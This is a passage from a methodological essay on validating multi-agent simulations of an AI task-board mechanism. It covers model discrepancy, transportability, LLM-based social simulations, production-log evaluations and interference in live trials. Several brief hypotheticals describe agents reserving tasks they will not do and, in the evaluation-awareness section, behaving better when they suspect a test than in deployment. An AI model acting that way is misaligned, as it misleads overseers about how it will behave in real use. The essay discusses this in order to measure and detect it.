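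z(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here f is the program's output, θ stands for the best values of its unknown settings, ε is measurement error, and δ is the model discrepancy. uq4covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* quotes Kennedy and O'Hagan's definition of discrepancy as the difference between the true average of the real process and the program's output at the true inputs.

For a coordination mechanism, the quantity of interest is the difference between two arms. The live effect equals the simulated effect plus a discrepancy, which would remain after infinitely many runs. If the discrepancy is independent of the chance variation between runs, then

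Var(predicted live effect) = s²/n + Var(δ),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between arms and n is the number of pairs of runs.

Suppose a simulated task board on which some claims appear late reduces repeated work by 5 points. With 15 pairs and a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the standard error is about 1 point. Suppose also that the discrepancy between the simulated and live effects has a standard deviation of 4 points and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The combined standard deviation is √(1 + 16), or 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for the live gain is roughly −3 to 13 points. An interval based on the runs alone would be 3 to 7 points.

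Running infinitely many seeds would narrow the wider interval only from 16.2 points to 15.7. Halving the discrepancy would reduce it to an interval of roughly 1 to 9 points with no extra runs. Under the current estimates, and assuming normal errors, the live gain has about a 69% chance of reaching the company's threshold of 3 points, and the board has an 11% chance of increasing repeated work. These figures are for the average live gain, and the result for one team in one month would vary more.

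Some of the simulation's error cancels when the researcher subtracts one arm from the other. If it overstates repeated work by 6 points both with and without the board, the difference is still correct. But stale claims and misread entries exist only in teams that have a board, so errors in modelling them don't cancel.

Leaving δ out amounts to assuming that the model is perfect, as explained in the *Discussion* of the subject from mogp-emulator, a software package for approximating slow simulations. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan show with a simple example that the omission can make estimates biased and overconfident. The same can happen with the company's 11%. A researcher who assumes random picks and fits the forgetting rate to the logs will conclude that agents forget the board nearly four times in ten. If they really forget it one time in ten and prefer obvious tasks, the fitted rate is too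 high because the model's rule for choosing tasks is wrong.

Adding δ to the equation does not solve this by itself, because the data cannot separate the effect of wrong settings from the effect of the discrepancy. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) advises that prior knowledge must tightly constrain at least one of the two. In Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's example, allowing for discrepancy gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but it recovered the true settings only when the assumptions about the discrepancy were realistic. The company's easiest remedy is to use the logs to count how often agents open the board. Even then, a model fitted to teams of 20 might predict badly for teams of 40.

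### Where an estimate of the discrepancy can come from

The 4-point discrepancy was an assumption. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, divide discrepancy into an internal part, which experiments on the program can measure, and an external part, which they can't. To measure the internal part, they suggest changing things the program normally holds fixed, by letting a constant drift over time, adding noise at each step and varying the starting conditions. The task-board researcher could vary the delay before claims appear and let the forgetting rate drift during a run. If the gain has a standard deviation of 3 points across these versions, after allowing for chance, that figure estimates the internal discrepancy.

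The external part needs expert judgement. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of expert assessment recommends asking someone who knows the model to list its defects and estimate how much correcting each would change the output. An expert on the task board might allow 2 points for agents that read a claim and ignore it, and 1 point each for crashed agents, urgent tasks added by managers and updates to the language model. If these errors are independent, their variances add to 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 16, which gives the standard deviation of 4 points. If the 3-point and 2-point errors always went in the same direction, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points.

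Such judgements are subjective, and an expert cannot list a defect that nobody has noticed. The usual assumption that the discrepancy averages zero may also be wrong. If the expert is confident that ignored claims will reduce the board's benefit, the 5-point estimate should be lowered before anyone puts an interval around it.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing earlier predictions with live results. A company that simulated several mechanisms before introducing them can calculate how far each prediction missed. Part of each miss is noise in the live measurement. If the misses have a standard deviation of 5 points and the live results have a standard error of 3, the discrepancy between simulation and reality is about √(25 − 9), or 4 points. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of informal assessment warns that this kind of comparison is helpful only with many observations, and that an estimated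 discrepancy of zero doesn't make the model perfect, since a flexible model can fit the data for the wrong reasons.

McCulloch and colleagues instead estimate discrepancy by running the model under many settings, measuring its error against the observation each time, and taking the variance of those errors. This measures how much the fit depends on the settings. A model that was wrong by 10 points under every setting would have a variance of zero, so the method would miss the kind of error that comes from leaving something out of the model.

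### How much a simulated success should raise confidence

Bayes's rule leads to the same conclusion about seeds. Suppose that 30% of proposed mechanisms work in live use, and that 90% of these also succeed in simulation. Of the mechanisms that fail live, 60% succeed in simulation. After a simulated success, the probability that a mechanism works live is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69,

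or about 39%. The simulation has raised it by only nine percentage points. If just 10% of live failures succeeded in simulation, the denominator would fall to 0.34 and the probability would rise to 79%.

Validation can lower that rate of false successes from 60% towards 10%, which adding more seeds can't do. A mechanism that fails live usually succeeds in simulation because the simulation leaves out whatever makes it fail. If the researcher compares the simulated delays with real logs and adds waiting for locks, a mechanism that would leave live agents waiting also fails in simulation.

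A company could estimate how often failed mechanisms succeed in simulation by simulating ones that it already knows have failed. Cursor's lock file would be a good test. If it succeeded, the simulation would be missing something important. If one of ten known failures succeeded, the estimated rate would be 10%, but the 95% interval would reach 45%. At a rate of 45%, a simulated success would raise the probability that a mechanism works in deployment from 30% to only 46%. Few companies are likely to have records of even ten failed mechanisms.

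If the two programs' errors are independent and the original rates of 90% and 60% still apply, success in a second program from another research group would raise the probability from 39% to 49%. The rise would be smaller if both programs left out the same things.

### Which differences matter

No simulation matches a deployment in every respect, so researchers need a way to tell which differences matter. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a successful trial shows that a policy worked somewhere, and that it will work elsewhere only if the right supporting conditions are present. In one of her examples, an experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, but the results were disappointing, partly because it had too few classrooms and qualified teachers.

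The board's effect on repeated work depends on agents seeing claims in time, usually respecting them, and being likely to collide without them. A difference between the simulation and the company matters if it changes one of these conditions or introduces something else that can stop the board from working. For example, a slower server that delays both arms equally will reduce the team's output but may leave the board's effect unchanged, while one that delays only the claims could eliminate that effect.

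Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers often list threats to such inferences but rarely state the conditions under which the inferences would be justified. They write that threats are "safer to cite than assumptions", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. In their method, the researcher draws a diagram of causes and marks each place where the experimental setting and the new one may differ. The researcher then applies a set of rules to determine whether the experimental results, combined with observations from the new setting, are enough to calculate the effect there. If they are, Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect transportable.

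Suppose the company's task lists differ in length from the simulated ones. The board reduces repeated work by 2 points in projects with long lists and by 8 points in projects with short lists. Half of the simulated projects had short lists, which gives the average of 5 points. If the board works equally well live for a list of a given length, then

live gain = Σ (simulated gain for lists of length z) × (live share of lists of length z).

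A company with short lists in only 10% of its projects should expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 points, which is below its 3-point threshold. The company can calculate this without a live experiment, because it can count its lists before it introduces a board.

Other differences need different treatment. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a case where two populations differ in how strongly the treatment changes an intermediate step. For the board, that step might be reading it, which live agents may do less often than simulated ones. The researcher can reweight the results by the live rate of reading, but a company that has never had a board can't observe that rate. In another case, the populations differ only in a stand-in for the real cause. If the company counts every subtask as a separate task, its lists look longer than the simulated ones even though the work is the same. Reweighting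 by the recorded length would then introduce an error.

The method makes the assumptions explicit, but it can't test them. A diagram includes only the differences that somebody thought of. Inferring a live effect from a simulation is also harder than inferring it from a trial in another city, because nearly every part of the diagram may differ, including how repeated work arises. If repeated work arises differently in some unknown way, no reweighting will work and the company needs a live experiment.

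### Common differences between simulation and deployment

Live agents usually have more tools and possible actions than simulated ones. A simulated agent can only pick a task from the list, whereas a live coding agent can split a task, fix a nearby bug or start something nobody listed. The board can't stop two agents from fixing the same unlisted bug. Reid and colleagues add that testing with few actions can hide an agent's inability to decide when and how to use its tools. They also point out that changing a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so a model validated on last month's agents may need validating again.

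The time horizon changes the result even in the simple version of the program. Most of the simulated repetition happens as the list runs out. If managers kept the list at 200 tasks by adding new ones, repeated work would stay near 4.6% without the board and be about 0.9% with it, so the benefit would fall from 13 points to less than 4. A long deployment can also accumulate problems that are barely noticeable in a short run. If one claim in 100 is never released because its owner crashed, about two tasks are blocked by the end of a 200-task project, and about 50 after 5,000 tasks.

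The mix of agents matters because the program assumes that each agent forgets the board independently. Agents built on the same language model may instead all misread the same entry at once, a failure that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. Mixing models reduces that risk, but one of them may ignore the board altogether.

Live agents may also adapt to the mechanism. Claiming a task carries no penalty, so an agent that learns from experience might reserve ten easy tasks, and the board would fill up with claimed tasks that nobody was doing. Simulated agents with fixed rules cannot learn to do this. Reid and colleagues warn that short tests can miss behaviour that appears only once agents adjust to one another's strategies.

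Hostile participants are a bigger problem, because they look for the mechanism's weakest point. If outsiders can post on the board, one of them could claim all 200 tasks and stop the whole team. The researcher learns little about such an attack by averaging over random seeds, because the attacker deliberately chooses the worst case. The researcher can simulate known attacks, but not one that nobody has thought of.

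Finally, the company may not be able to measure the outcome as the program does. The program records which tasks are repeats, while a live team needs a person or another program to judge whether two pieces of code do the same job. Suppose the board cuts repeated work from 18% to 13%. If the company detects 60% of repeats both with and without the board, it will measure a fall from 10.8% to 7.8%, or 3 points instead of 5. If the claims on the board make repeats easier to detect, so that the company finds 90% of them with the board, measured repetition will rise from 10.8% to 11.7% even though actual repetition has fallen.

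Reid and colleagues observe that a more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to calibrate to a particular one. Each feature added to the program needs settings, and the company may have no data for them. It therefore makes sense to begin with features that affect the board's supporting conditions, such as delayed or ignored claims.

### Multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor

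Reid and colleagues propose a simple correction for failure rates. If a mechanism fails in a fraction p of simulated runs, the company multiplies p by a safety factor n to estimate the live rate:

live failure rate ≈ p × n.

They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex setting. If the board stalls in 10% of simulated runs and the factor is 3, the company should plan for stalls in 30% of live projects. This is more cautious than using the simulated rate unchanged, and a manager can apply it without statistics.

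But the company can't work out from its confidence in a simulation what factor to multiply its 10% failure rate by. With a factor of 2, it might accept the board, and with a factor of 5, it would expect half of its projects to stall. A factor of 12 would give an impossible failure rate of 120%. Someone would still have to choose the factor if the company multiplied the odds instead, but the result would always be a possible rate. With a factor of 12, odds of 1 to 9 would become 12 to 9, or 57%.

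The safety factor is the ratio of the live failure rate to the simulated one, so estimating it requires live data. Engineers can set safety factors for bridges because they have long records of how beams and cables break. Nobody has a comparable record for coordination mechanisms, and building one would be slow. If 2% of live projects stall, 500 projects will include only about ten stalls, and the estimated factor will have a standard error of about a third of its value. By then the company will know the live failure rate and will need the factor only for its next mechanism, which may fail for different reasons.

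The factor by which live failure rates exceed simulated ones may also differ between the arms. Suppose 4% of simulated projects fail without the board and 2% fail with it. If the factor is 5 for both arms, the live rates are 20% and 10%, so the board still looks safer. But the board introduces locks and stale claims that the program represents poorly. If the factor is 15 for the arm with the board, that arm's live failure rate is 30%, and the company would be better off without the board.

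When the simulation shows no failures, multiplying its failure rate by any factor gives an estimate of zero. One remedy is to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. After 50 runs without a failure, that bound is 5.8%, so a factor of 3 gives a cautious live rate of 17%. However, adding more successful runs lowers the bound, and therefore the estimate, without making the simulation more realistic. After 5,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.06%, and even a factor of 10 raises it to only 0.6%.

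Reid and colleagues recognise that seeing no failures in simulation doesn't prove there will be none. For rare failures, they recommend stress tests rather than many repetitions under normal conditions. Such tests reveal how a mechanism can fail but not how often it will. A better formula would add a term for failures that the program cannot produce:

live failure rate ≈ p × n + q.

The estimate can stay above zero even when every simulated run succeeds, because q does not depend on p. The value of q has to come from expert judgement, records of similar systems or live trials.

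## Language-model agents as simulated participants

A simulation can use a language model to represent a person or to test how the model itself behaves. A city that wants to know whether residents would save water in a drought might use language models to play the residents. A company might test a task board with copies of the model that will later write its code.

These two uses need different evidence. The city has to show that its model behaves as people do. The company doesn't need its agents to resemble people, and its simulated agents may be nearly identical to the live ones. But the simulated tasks are short, the tools may be fake, and mistakes have no consequences. The company has to show that the model behaves the same way when these conditions change.

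### Models in place of people

Researchers often don't compare their simulated people with real ones. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers that simulated human social behaviour with interacting language models. They judged a study by whether it tested the outcome or mechanism it was about, used human data or pre-registered benchmarks, and reported several runs. They concluded that studies often rely on behaviour that merely looks plausible, or on outcomes only loosely tied to the mechanism.

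An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), counts how 35 papers checked their simulations. In 14 papers, a main check was whether the simulation resembled a well-known social pattern. Twelve relied mainly on the judgement of people or other language models, and 12 on human data, though some papers fell into more than one group. Sixteen used human data as either a main or a secondary check. One person classified all the papers, and the search ended in March 2025.

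Comparing a simulation with human data can show that it reproduces an effect but gets its size wrong. In one of the reviewed simulations, agents followed an early like or dislike, as Reddit users do, but more strongly. The simulation would have passed a test that checked only whether the effect was present.

The spread of behaviour can be wrong too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found less of it among language models than among people. Suppose the city's residents use 100 litres of water a day on average, but one in 20 uses 500. If every simulated resident uses about 100, the average is right, but the simulation has no heavy users, so it can't be used to test whether a fine would deter them.

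Wu and Xiao cite a larger audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues. A version dated September 2026 checks 576 simulations from 350 papers against six principles, following a pre-registered plan.

| Principle | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or outlook | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
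| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researcher compares the results with human data, not with another model | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations met all six criteria. The figure for minimal control is uncertain because it depends on who judges the prompts. Of six language models used as judges, GPT-5.6 Terra found too much steering in 72% of the prompts, while Gemini 3.7 Flash found it in only 27%.

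Zhou and colleagues then repeated five published experiments with designs that followed the principles more closely.

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | The share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | The share of "balanced" groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
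| A message passed along a chain of agents | Removed an instruction to be accurate | The meaning changed faster |
| Following the majority | Agents heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally | Agents followed the majority less (odds ratio 1.54) |
| Growth of a social network | Agents met in conversation instead of reading friend counts | Friendships remained very unequally distributed |

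The fake-news experiment is the clearest case, because the original prompt told agents to prefer information that fitted their beliefs, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. The evidence on following the majority is weaker, because agents that have to infer the majority's opinion from a discussion may get it wrong. They would then follow it less often even if their tendency to conform were the same.

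The result for groups of three is also hard to interpret. A group counts as balanced unless it has exactly two friendly pairs and one hostile pair. If each pair shares one relationship, five of the eight possible patterns are balanced, so random ties would produce a balanced group 62.5% of the time. The original 60.7% may therefore show no preference for balance.

Zhou and colleagues chose experiments that had public code and broke at least one of two principles. The five cases show that such flaws can create a result, but not how often they do. The network experiment broke three principles and its main result still held, so a flawed design doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion.

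Supporters of these simulations often want to supplement human participants rather than replace them. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, argue that language models make it cheaper to pilot experiments and develop theories, but acknowledge that the models don't always match people. Wu and Xiao list other encouraging results, including a 2026 *Nature* article in which language models predicted the aggregate outcomes of survey experiments. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes AgentSociety, a platform whose developers check it against two large surveys of human attitudes.

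This evidence supports using models to choose which surveys to run on people. It is less relevant to coordination mechanisms, whose effect depends on how agents respond to one another over time. For example, a model could correctly predict the average answer to "would you report a neighbour who wastes water?" but not what happens after the first report.

Fan and colleagues also address the objection that nobody can see why a language model acts as it does. In one of their tasks, an agent chooses between a certain 50 tokens and an even chance of a larger or smaller prize. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find a feature linked to risk-taking. They can then amplify that feature to test whether the agent gambles more. Steering the model this way generally worked better than a basic prompt, though the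 advantage narrowed when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Such experiments can identify what changes the model's choices, but finding out whether it also affects human choices requires experiments with people.

### Four human experiments rebuilt for agents

Experiments designed for people can also measure how well agents work together, whether or not they resemble people. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, rebuilt four of them:

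- In Shape Factory, each agent makes one shape cheaply and has to trade for the others it needs.
- In DayTrader, agents invest either privately or in a shared fund that earns more for the group.
- In Hidden Profile, three agents choose a candidate, and they can identify the best one only by combining facts that each of them holds separately.
- In the Map Task, a guide describes a route to a follower who has to draw it.

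Chen and colleagues ran the tasks with four models and varied group size, message limits and what agents could see of one another's progress. They also used an ordinary prompt, which described the agent's persona and the task, and a second prompt that added advice from research on collaboration, such as keeping track of what teammates know. The table gives the share of DayTrader investments that went to the shared fund, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the added advice.

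| Model | 3 agents | 3 agents, limited messages | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.2% / 82.9% | 0% / 5% | 63.7% / 15.4% | 0% / 13.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% / 56.8% | 0% / 83.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.4% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5% / 3.7% | 0% / 1.8% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 0.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% / 83.1% | 0% / 6.7% | 1.2% / 83.8% | 0.8% / 64.3% |

The advice raised cooperation among three Claude agents from 0% to 83.1% but lowered it among six Llama agents from 63.7% to 15.4%, so testing only one of these combinations would have misled a researcher about the other.

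Chen and colleagues write that limiting messages reduced cooperation in all four models, but their figures don't support this. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen's and Claude's cooperation was already at zero before messages were limited. With the advice, Qwen's cooperation rose from 56.8% to 83.1% when they were limited.

The study presents its measurements as stable, but the main tables give no margins of error. Every accuracy score in Hidden Profile is a multiple of one third, which is what a single run with three agents would produce. In Shape Factory, the average earnings of the Llama and Qwen agents with the ordinary prompt matched exactly in each of the five conditions. Two different models would rarely match this closely, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. The study is useful as a set of tests that others can repeat with more seeds, but it is weak evidence for ranking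 the models.

### A commons experiment repeated with newer models

Piatti et al. (2024) introduced GovSim, which tests whether language models can share a resource without exhausting it. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) repeated the GovSim experiments with recent small open models and examined three of the original claims.

Later results supported the claim that GovSim is a useful platform for studying sustainable cooperation, but contradicted the claim that only the largest and most powerful models can sustain the resource. Several recent small models managed it, most notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters. These exceptions appeared within two years of the original finding, which described the models available in 2024 rather than a general limit on small models.

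The third claim was that agents do better when they reason by universalization, asking what would happen if everybody acted as they do. Silverio et al. confirmed the improvement but attributed most of it to the numbers in the instructions.

A hypothetical lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles by the next, up to that limit. Five fishers can each take ten tonnes a month, and the lake will always refill. A prompt that says "if everyone takes more than ten tonnes, the stock will shrink" encourages the agent to think about others, but it also gives the agent the sustainable catch. Silverio et al. found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

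The reason agents show restraint in a simulation matters in deployment because a safe limit isn't always known. A company can tell 20 agents to each use no more than a twentieth of a computing budget. But if the agents share a database that slows down unpredictably under load, nobody may be able to state a safe limit. Agents that succeeded in the simulation by following a stated limit could then overload the database, even though they had seemed to understand the need for restraint.

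A researcher can separate the two explanations with four arms: the number alone, the moral reasoning alone, both, and neither. This is the same idea as the placebo board. It needs twice as many runs as a two-arm comparison, but it also shows whether the reasoning helps more when the agent has the number.

### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a prompt can change a result even when the meaning stays the same. Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts of their fake-news experiment in this way. Removing the instruction to show bias reduced the share of believers by 23.3 percentage points with the original wording and by 16.1 points with the new one. The direction of the effect held, but testing only one wording would have made its size seem more certain than it was.

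Wu and Xiao found something similar in their gossip experiments. The effect of a bad report persisted across five rewordings, but adding a percentage could nearly eliminate it in some models. Researchers should therefore write several versions of a prompt before the main runs and report the result for each.

Several model families serve the same purpose when the claim is about language models in general. Suppose a researcher tests a board on m models with n pairs of runs each. If the board's true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of τ, and the difference between arms varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, then the average effect has a variance of

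τ²/m + s²/(mn).

With three models, 15 pairs per model, τ = 5 points and s = 3.8 points, the standard error is 2.9 points. Raising the number of pairs per model to 1,000 leaves it at 2.9, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from testing only three models. With 12 models and 15 pairs per model, it would fall to about 1.5 points. The same formula applies to wordings, although neither the models nor the wordings are a random sample of all possible ones.

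A company that will deploy one model with one prompt should test exactly that model and prompt, including any steering instructions. An instruction to respect colleagues' claims would be a flaw in a study of whether cooperation emerges by itself, but it belongs in the company's simulation because it is part of the mechanism being tested. The company should also test a few small edits to the prompt, since somebody will probably edit the live version within weeks.

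Researchers need to record the model version and the date, because behaviour can drift under an unchanged model name, as it did in Wu and Xiao's experiments. A simple check is to have the model repeat the same 100 decisions before each batch of runs. If the answers have shifted by more than chance would explain, the researchers should rerun both arms before comparing them.

### Textbook games in the training data

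Language models learn from books and articles that describe famous experiments and their results. A model that recognises the experiment may repeat the published result, in which case the simulation reveals nothing new about the mechanism.

To test how easily this could happen, Zhou and colleagues showed six recent models the instructions from their 576 simulations and asked what each simulation was designed to study. The models answered correctly 65.2% of the time. Their accuracy was 95% for bargaining games, 91% for public goods and shared resources, and 47% for collaboration and division of labour, the category closest to the task board.

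An earlier test with older models gave 50.8%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models make the problem worse. That may be true, but the earlier test covered only 39 papers, so the difference may come from which simulations were chosen.

The test also shows only that a model can work out the purpose when asked, not that it reasons about the purpose during a run. The experiment with friends and enemies provides some evidence that this happens, because agents sometimes cited the relevant psychological theory in their reasoning before choosing a side. When Zhou and colleagues tested the changes to this experiment separately, concealing its purpose reduced the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points.

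People can behave the same way. Zhou and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

A researcher can disguise a game by giving it a new story, renaming the choices and, most importantly, changing the payoffs. Suppose the published version makes it best to cooperate until the other player cheats, but the new payoffs make it best to forgive one instance of cheating. An agent that repeats the published answer will then do measurably worse. The researcher can also ask a separate copy of the model to guess what the new game is about, and the disguise has failed if the copy names the original.

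A disguise can also change the task, since an agent may behave differently with fish than with money. Running the familiar and disguised versions side by side helps measure this effect. If several disguises give similar results and the familiar version differs from all of them, the difference is probably due to the agent recognizing the familiar version.

### Identical copies and shared mistakes

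Many mechanisms rely on agents checking one another, which helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a certain type of bug 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If they are identical copies that always make the same errors, all five miss it 20% of the time.

In the Hidden Profile task, agents often failed together. *CollabSim* reports results for 16 combinations of model, prompt and message limit, each with three copies of one model. All three agents chose the wrong candidate in ten combinations and the right one in four, and they disagreed in the other two. If all 48 votes had been independent, with the overall accuracy of about 31%, only about six of the 16 results would have been unanimous.

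Shared training is only one possible reason the agents agreed on the wrong candidate. Some models were better at the task than others, the agents talked before voting, and the task was designed to make the wrong candidate look better until they combined their facts. Groups of people often agree on the wrong candidate too. To isolate the effect of using copies, a researcher could compare groups of copies of one model with groups of different models that are equally accurate individually. The agents should also vote before any discussion, because they may influence one another once they start talking.

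Giving copies of a model different backgrounds may help. In the experiment with friends and enemies, varied profiles reduced the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, so the agents' uniformity had affected the collective result. But a profile changes only the prompt, so two copies with different profiles may still overlook the same bug. Mixing model families is a stronger remedy if the families make different errors.

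Researchers who simulate people with copies of one language model get a population that is too uniform. But if a company tests a deployment with a mix of models and then deploys 20 copies of the cheapest one, its simulation is too varied and would understate the chance that all 20 fail at once.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which differs from recognising a textbook game. An agent that has never seen a task board might still notice that the project has no history, the customer is called "Example Ltd" and every file dates from the same minute. It might then behave more carefully than it would in deployment.

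Awareness alone does not make a simulation misleading. Suppose an agent sometimes reserves tasks that it does not intend to do. Let a be the share of situations that the agent takes to be tests, t the rate of such false claims when it thinks it is in a test, and w the rate when it thinks it is at work. The overall rate is

at + (1 − a)w.

The live rate therefore exceeds the simulated one by

(a_sim − a_live)(w − t).

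For example, an agent might make false claims 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 60% of simulated situations, its rate of false claims in simulation is 4.6%. If it suspects one in only 5% of live situations, its live rate is 9.55%, about twice as high. The gap disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour.

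Agents' awareness of being tested can also differ between the arms. If the board looks artificial and the ordinary task list does not, agents may behave better in the arm with the board because it looks like a test. The researcher would then credit the board with an improvement that won't last in live use. A placebo board that looks just as artificial would help detect this.

Both parts of the formula are hard to measure. Asking an agent during a run whether it suspects a test may give it the idea. Researchers can instead have a separate copy read the record afterwards, or search the agents' written reasoning for mentions of tests, though an agent may suspect one without writing it down. Results on textbook games are only a rough guide, because guessing what an experiment is about differs from suspecting a test in the middle of a job.

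To test whether agents behave differently when they suspect a simulation, the researcher can run the same tasks with and without the clues. One version uses a project with invented names and an empty history, and the other uses copies of real files with confidential details removed. If the rate of false claims rises from 4% in the first version to 8% in the second, awareness of the simulation is a plausible explanation. But realistic files are also longer and harder to read, so the researcher should check whether ordinary mistakes rise as well.

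### Evaluations built from production data

OpenAI has built evaluations from production conversations, which are recorded while a system is in live use. The researcher cuts off a recorded conversation before one of the model's replies and asks a new model to write that reply. Because the situations come from real use, this removes many of the clues that the model is being tested.

A company that already has a task board could do the same with its logs. It would show the new model 2,000 recorded moments when an agent was about to choose a task, and count the false claims. Suppose it counts 40 (2%), then deploys the model and finds 60 in 2,000 live decisions (3%). The live rate is one percentage point higher than predicted, with a 95% interval from almost zero to two points if the decisions are independent. Decisions from the same project usually aren't, so the company should calculate the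 interval by treating projects, rather than decisions, as the independent units.

This comparison tests the prediction, which few simulations of coordination do. For the test to be fair, the company has to settle what counts as a false claim before deployment and have the same person or program judge both sets of decisions.

Replaying records works best for single decisions. If the new model picks task 12 where the old one picked task 63, the log doesn't contain the other agents' reactions to that choice. The company then has to go back to simulating the team, though from a realistic starting position. It may also have to invent the replies of any tools, and a strange reply could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

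The logs also come only from the old system. If the previous agents left the board half empty, they won't include the crowded boards that a more active model might create. A company that has never had a board has no logs of one. It can use its real task lists and files, but it has to invent the other agents' claims.

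## Trying the mechanism in live use

The company can use replayed logs to test an agent's next choice, but not how its colleagues will react to it. To find that out, the company has to let a real team use the board. It could run a randomised trial, giving the board to half of the agents and comparing them with the other half, but this only works if one agent's treatment doesn't change the other agents' results. Statisticians call this kind of effect between agents interference.

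### Half a team as the control group

Suppose the company's software posts every agent's claim automatically, but only 10 of the 20 agents, chosen at random, can read the board. Two agents clash if they work on the same task in the same round. The table gives an agent's chance of clashing with at least one other agent in the first round, when 200 tasks are open. It assumes that agents that can read the board always check it.

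| Who can read the board | Clashes among readers | Clashes among non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 9.1% |
| Half of the agents | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Everybody | 0% | – |

The agents without the board also benefit from it, because readers avoid tasks that non-readers have claimed. Readers still clash with non-readers who choose after them. The measured benefit is therefore a little over 4 points, less than half of the 9.1 points that the company would gain by giving every agent the board. Repeating the trial would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this underestimate.

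Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. Agents that read the board might use it to find the easy tasks first and leave the hard ones to the others. They would then finish more tasks and the others fewer, so comparing the number of tasks each agent finishes would show a benefit even if the team gained nothing.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) measured this kind of exaggeration at Airbnb, where a guest who finds one home too expensive may book a similar one. The experiment raised the guest fee for stays with long-standing hosts in one arm and lowered it in the other. The researchers grouped homes that people tended to view in the same search, and ran two trials at once. They assigned each home separately in a quarter of the groups, and assigned each of the remaining groups as a whole to one arm.

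With separate assignment, the higher fee seemed to reduce bookings by 0.207 per home (Airbnb rescaled the number to keep the real one private). Holtz and colleagues attribute 32.6% of that reduction to interference. They regard their estimate of the bias as a lower bound, which makes sense because guests can still switch between groups. In a second experiment, on price suggestions for hosts, they estimated the share at 54%, but the difference between the two trial designs was not statistically significant, which shows that interference can be hard to measure even for a company as large as Airbnb.

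### Whole teams and alternating weeks

Assigning whole teams to one arm or the other avoids the bias within teams and measures the effect of giving everybody the board, but each team then counts as one observation. If repeated work varies between teams with a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 3-point reduction again takes about 63 teams per arm. Carlini's compiler project cost just under $20,000, and 126 projects at that price would cost about $2.5 million. A company with eight teams, four in each arm, could reliably detect only reductions of about 14 points or more.

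The teams also have to be separate. If two teams work on the same files, claims in one can influence choices in the other.

A company with a single team can instead switch the board on for randomly chosen weeks and off for the rest. All the agents are in the same condition at any one time, and the team serves as its own control. According to *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), online platforms that want to limit interference generally either use this method or assign whole groups to a condition. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) cites accounts of switching at the ride-hailing company Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash. With ten weeks in each condition and a weekly standard deviation of 6 points, the trial could reliably detect a reduction of about 8 points.

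The weakness of switching is that one week can affect the next. If the team finishes more tasks in a week with the board, the following week starts with a shorter list, and agents collide more often on a shorter list. The week without the board then looks worse than it should, so the trial exaggerates the board's benefit. The company can prevent this by starting every week with a new list of the same length. It can also clear the agents' memories, which nobody can do with human staff. Longer periods reduce carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare. *Shadow Prices* adds that switching is not feasible for significant changes to a user interface.

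### Silent running and staged release

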